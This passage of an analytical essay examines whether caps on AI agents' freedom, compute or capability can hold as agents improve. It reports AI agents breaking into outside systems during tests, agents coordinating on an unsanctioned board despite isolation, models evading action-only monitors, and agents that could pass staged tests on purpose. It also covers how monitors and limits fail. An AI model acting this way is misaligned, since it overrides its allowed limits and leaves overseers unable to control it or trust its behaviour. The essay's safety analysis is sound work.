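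If the human total grew by 2% a year, the crossing in the 18-month case would come only about a week later. Even if people doubled their abilities every year, it would still come at 33 months.

Education takes years, and nothing suggests it could multiply a person's abilities several times every year. Only AI is growing fast enough to do that. If a person's options include whatever an AI agent would do for them, total human freedom rises with total AI freedom, and the cap may never restrict the agents. But agents would then supply most of the human freedom that is meant to balance their own.

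ank's separate limits on the number of agents and their working hours would fail at different times. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated how many agents could run on the chips that projected memory supplies allow manufacturers to make from 2025 to 2027. The answer is tens to hundreds of millions for the most capable models, and about 1.9 billion for an efficient one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is less than half of the 4 billion or so that ank would allow. But agents can work day and night, so 1.9 billion of them could put in as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers, which is roughly one for every person alive, children included.

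A relative cap lets the AI total grow only as fast as the human total once the two are equal. Under ank's growth rule, that restriction would apply immediately. If the human total grows by 2% a year and the capacity to run agents grows by 360%, obeying the rule means leaving nearly all the new capacity unused. This is a much bigger demand than "no more freedom than people" suggests, though ank might welcome it.

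A human floor doesn't loosen in this way, because its level depends only on people. In Yang and colleagues' bystander experiments, harm did not rise steadily with ability, so a stronger agent won't necessarily push anyone below the floor. But it could do so faster. Monthly inspections that would catch an agent taking a year to undermine human power will be too late if the agent needs only an afternoon.

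### Overseers who can't see every option

An overseer can enforce a cap on an agent's options only if they know what those options are. In the three-room example, suppose the person keeps the agent out of room C by locking the door and holding the key. The overseer counts two rooms for the agent, A and B. If a stronger agent then works out how to take the door off its hinges, it has three rooms available, although the rule hasn't changed and the overseer still counts two.

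In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that unpredictability is built into general intelligence. An agent useful enough to act without constant guidance must invent its own subgoals and methods, so people can't anticipate everything it might do. Minai also considers total monitoring of an autonomous agent impossible by definition, and concludes that people should expect behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as they do from other people and trained animals. This is a good argument against trying to list an agent's every option in advance, but it doesn't rule out narrower limits, such as a bank-enforced spending cap.

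Evidence from 2026 suggests oversight is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

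METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the claim could stop being true as soon as capability grows, and the change might go unnoticed.

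Commercial secrecy makes measurement even harder. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and the redactions may even be good for safety, but they leave outsiders to take much of the assessment on trust.

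As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have. These steps should help with facts that the company knows and the public doesn't, but they won't reveal options that the company hasn't thought of.

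### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot.

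Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models, also during cybersecurity tests, broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

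These incidents are weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work, since the tests were exercises in attacking computers, but they are better evidence about barriers. In Anthropic's cases, a human mistake had removed the barrier, so the models didn't have to defeat it, and they did not restrain themselves. The OpenAI case is a bigger problem for caps on single agents, because hundreds of agents worked together despite isolation that was supposed to keep their abilities separate. A budget for the whole group would have been a better fit, although a budget for computing power alone would not have kept the agents out of anyone's systems.

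The incidents also weaken the case for relying on any single technical barrier. Engineers will misconfigure things again, and a more capable agent will probably find more of their mistakes. A payment limit that both the harness and the bank enforce can still work after one mistake, provided the two don't share a flaw.

### Competition from agents without limits

Even a limit that works perfectly on one company's agents doesn't restrain anyone else's. Limits also tend to reduce performance. Overman and Bayati's penalty, for example, halved the share of coding problems their agent solved. Customers may prefer an agent without the penalty, and investors may prefer the company that makes it.

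Suppose a tenth of the world's agents ignore a limit and their total multiplies by 4.6 each year, while the total for agents that obey it only doubles. These numbers are invented, except for the 4.6. The agents that ignore the limit would overtake the others in about 32 months, even if they never attacked anyone.

Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the projected computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. A rule that left half of it idle could cost the industry more than a trillion dollars a year. But they also think demand may not grow fast enough to use all this capacity. A cap would cost much less if many of the agents had no work to do.

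One argument for restraint concerns AI agents' goals rather than their budgets. A goal is "scope-sensitive" if more is always better, as with maximising profit or spreading one's values across the universe. Curing a particular disease is a limited goal because it can be completed. An agent with only limited goals gains little from taking over the world, so many such agents could coexist, and no single set of values would have to dominate the future. An AI that perfectly shared its owner's unlimited ambitions might impose them on everyone. Advocates add that few customers want to take over the world, so restrained agents should still find plenty of buyers.

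This plan needs a lot of coordination. Developers and governments would have to stop anyone from deploying a powerful agent with unlimited goals. If somebody did so anyway, the restrained agents would have to care enough about not being dominated to resist it together. Advocates concede that this would probably take more agents if they were restrained than if they were aligned and had bigger ambitions. The number needed also depends on how easy it is to take over the world. Resource caps weaken this defence because the defenders would be short of the resources they needed.

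It is also hard to say what counts as restrained. One agent might have the limited goal of writing a plan to maximise profit, and another the limited goal of carrying out whatever plan is in the file. Together they maximise profit, so, as with subagents, limiting each agent does not limit the combined system.

Some company leaders now want the law to provide the coordination. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They include outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. On China, Amodei argues that the United States can slow it down in other ways, such as chip controls, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A national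 law would stop domestic rivals from undercutting each other, but whether it could last for long without an international agreement depends on the size of that lead and how quickly ideas leak.

### Limits that tighten as agents improve

If fixed limits go out of date, one answer is to tie them to what AI can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a particular milestone.

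A limit based on loss accounts for algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm lowers the loss and brings the limit closer. It also handles sudden changes better than a timetable does. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports OpenAI figures, measured on the company's own code, in which the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A timetable based on the earlier trend would have underestimated the later rate of decline by a factor of about seven.

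The measure misses capability gained after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Lorica also reports two of Anthropic's objections. A limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

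*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick easily but might miss subtler ones. They might also be unsure whether an unusual training method was cheating.

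Larsen and colleagues worry more about an "overhang", meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a developer that waited one year could train six times as efficiently when the limit ended, and someone could steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, preferably with limits on algorithmic research as well, because even a temporary delay gives people more time. This seems reasonable if people use the time well, since the proposal would backfire only if the rush at the end did more harm than the delay did good.

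A rule that tightens in proportion to capability needs a scale on which each extra point means the same increase in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps like degrees Celsius. If a rule cut an agent's budget by a tenth for each extra point, it might cut the budget very little after a dangerous improvement and a lot after a trivial one. Tightening the limits at a few thresholds avoids this problem because it only requires ranking agents by capability, though someone still has to choose the thresholds.

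Regulators would also face delays and false alarms. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by nearly 80% in three months. Ho and colleagues' method also raised the alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which no speed-up had occurred. A regulator who tightened limits at every alarm would often do so needlessly, but waiting for confirmation would add to the delay.

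A company that judges its own progress against a threshold may also be slow to announce that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which roughly means that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before and that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) thought Anthropic had already crossed it, after reading the public version of METR's assessment. The disagreement may be honest, because METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But if a limit takes effect at a threshold, someone other than the company needs to decide when the threshold has been crossed.

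Another possibility is to slow the growth itself by capping the computing power that companies use for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

up to a constant, with labour including the work of AI. If AI multiplies labour by ten and computing power also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. If a cap holds computing power fixed, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. The cap would therefore help a good deal without stopping the acceleration. The exponents are guesses, although Tadepalli says that the main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation.

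### Limits for a transition

A limit may not have to be permanent. It could restrict agents only until people can check their goals or monitor them reliably, which is the idea behind Pachocki's milestones. Forethought's payments to risk-averse agents are also meant for such a period. Temporary limits are also less demanding for developers, who might never agree to permanent ones.

The plan works only if oversight improves before the limit fails. Suppose again that agents have a tenth of the human total, and that reliable monitoring is three years away. The AI total would stay below the human total until then only if it grew by a factor of no more than about 2.15 a year, less than half the recent rate. The UK AI Security Institute's findings suggest that monitoring is getting harder, so three years may be optimistic.

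A temporary limit also needs a condition for ending it. If the limit ends on a fixed date, companies only have to wait. Tying its end to a milestone in oversight gives them a reason to do the necessary research, but also a reason to declare success early. Ending the limit too early is riskier with stronger agents, because they may be able to gain the near-absolute power that, according to Tarsney, makes moderate enforcement useless.

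### Limits that an agent accepts

An agent that agreed with its limits would not look for ways around them. It might even apply them in situations nobody foresaw, such as when it discovered a loophole. Every other limit discussed here gets harder to enforce as agents improve, but limits that an agent agreed with could become more effective, because a cleverer agent would better understand their purpose.

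Minai doubts that this would last. An agent that keeps learning could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour, either gradually through new experience or by deliberate choice. Gallow argues, by contrast, that agents with random desires tend to keep those desires unchanged, though only if they can control how they change. Developers can also retrain or replace an agent, so its values only have to last until the next check, provided that the check works.

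It is hard to check whether an agent accepts its limits or is waiting for a better opportunity, because it may behave identically in both cases while the limits are strong. The difference would show when the limits failed, as in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where the models did not hold back. Developers could learn something from staged failures, in which a barrier appears to be missing but a hidden one remains. But an agent that can recognise a staged test can also pass it on purpose, and people would need to read its reasoning to detect this. Until they can do that reliably, replacing external limits with an agent's agreement is risky, though the agreement is useful alongside them.
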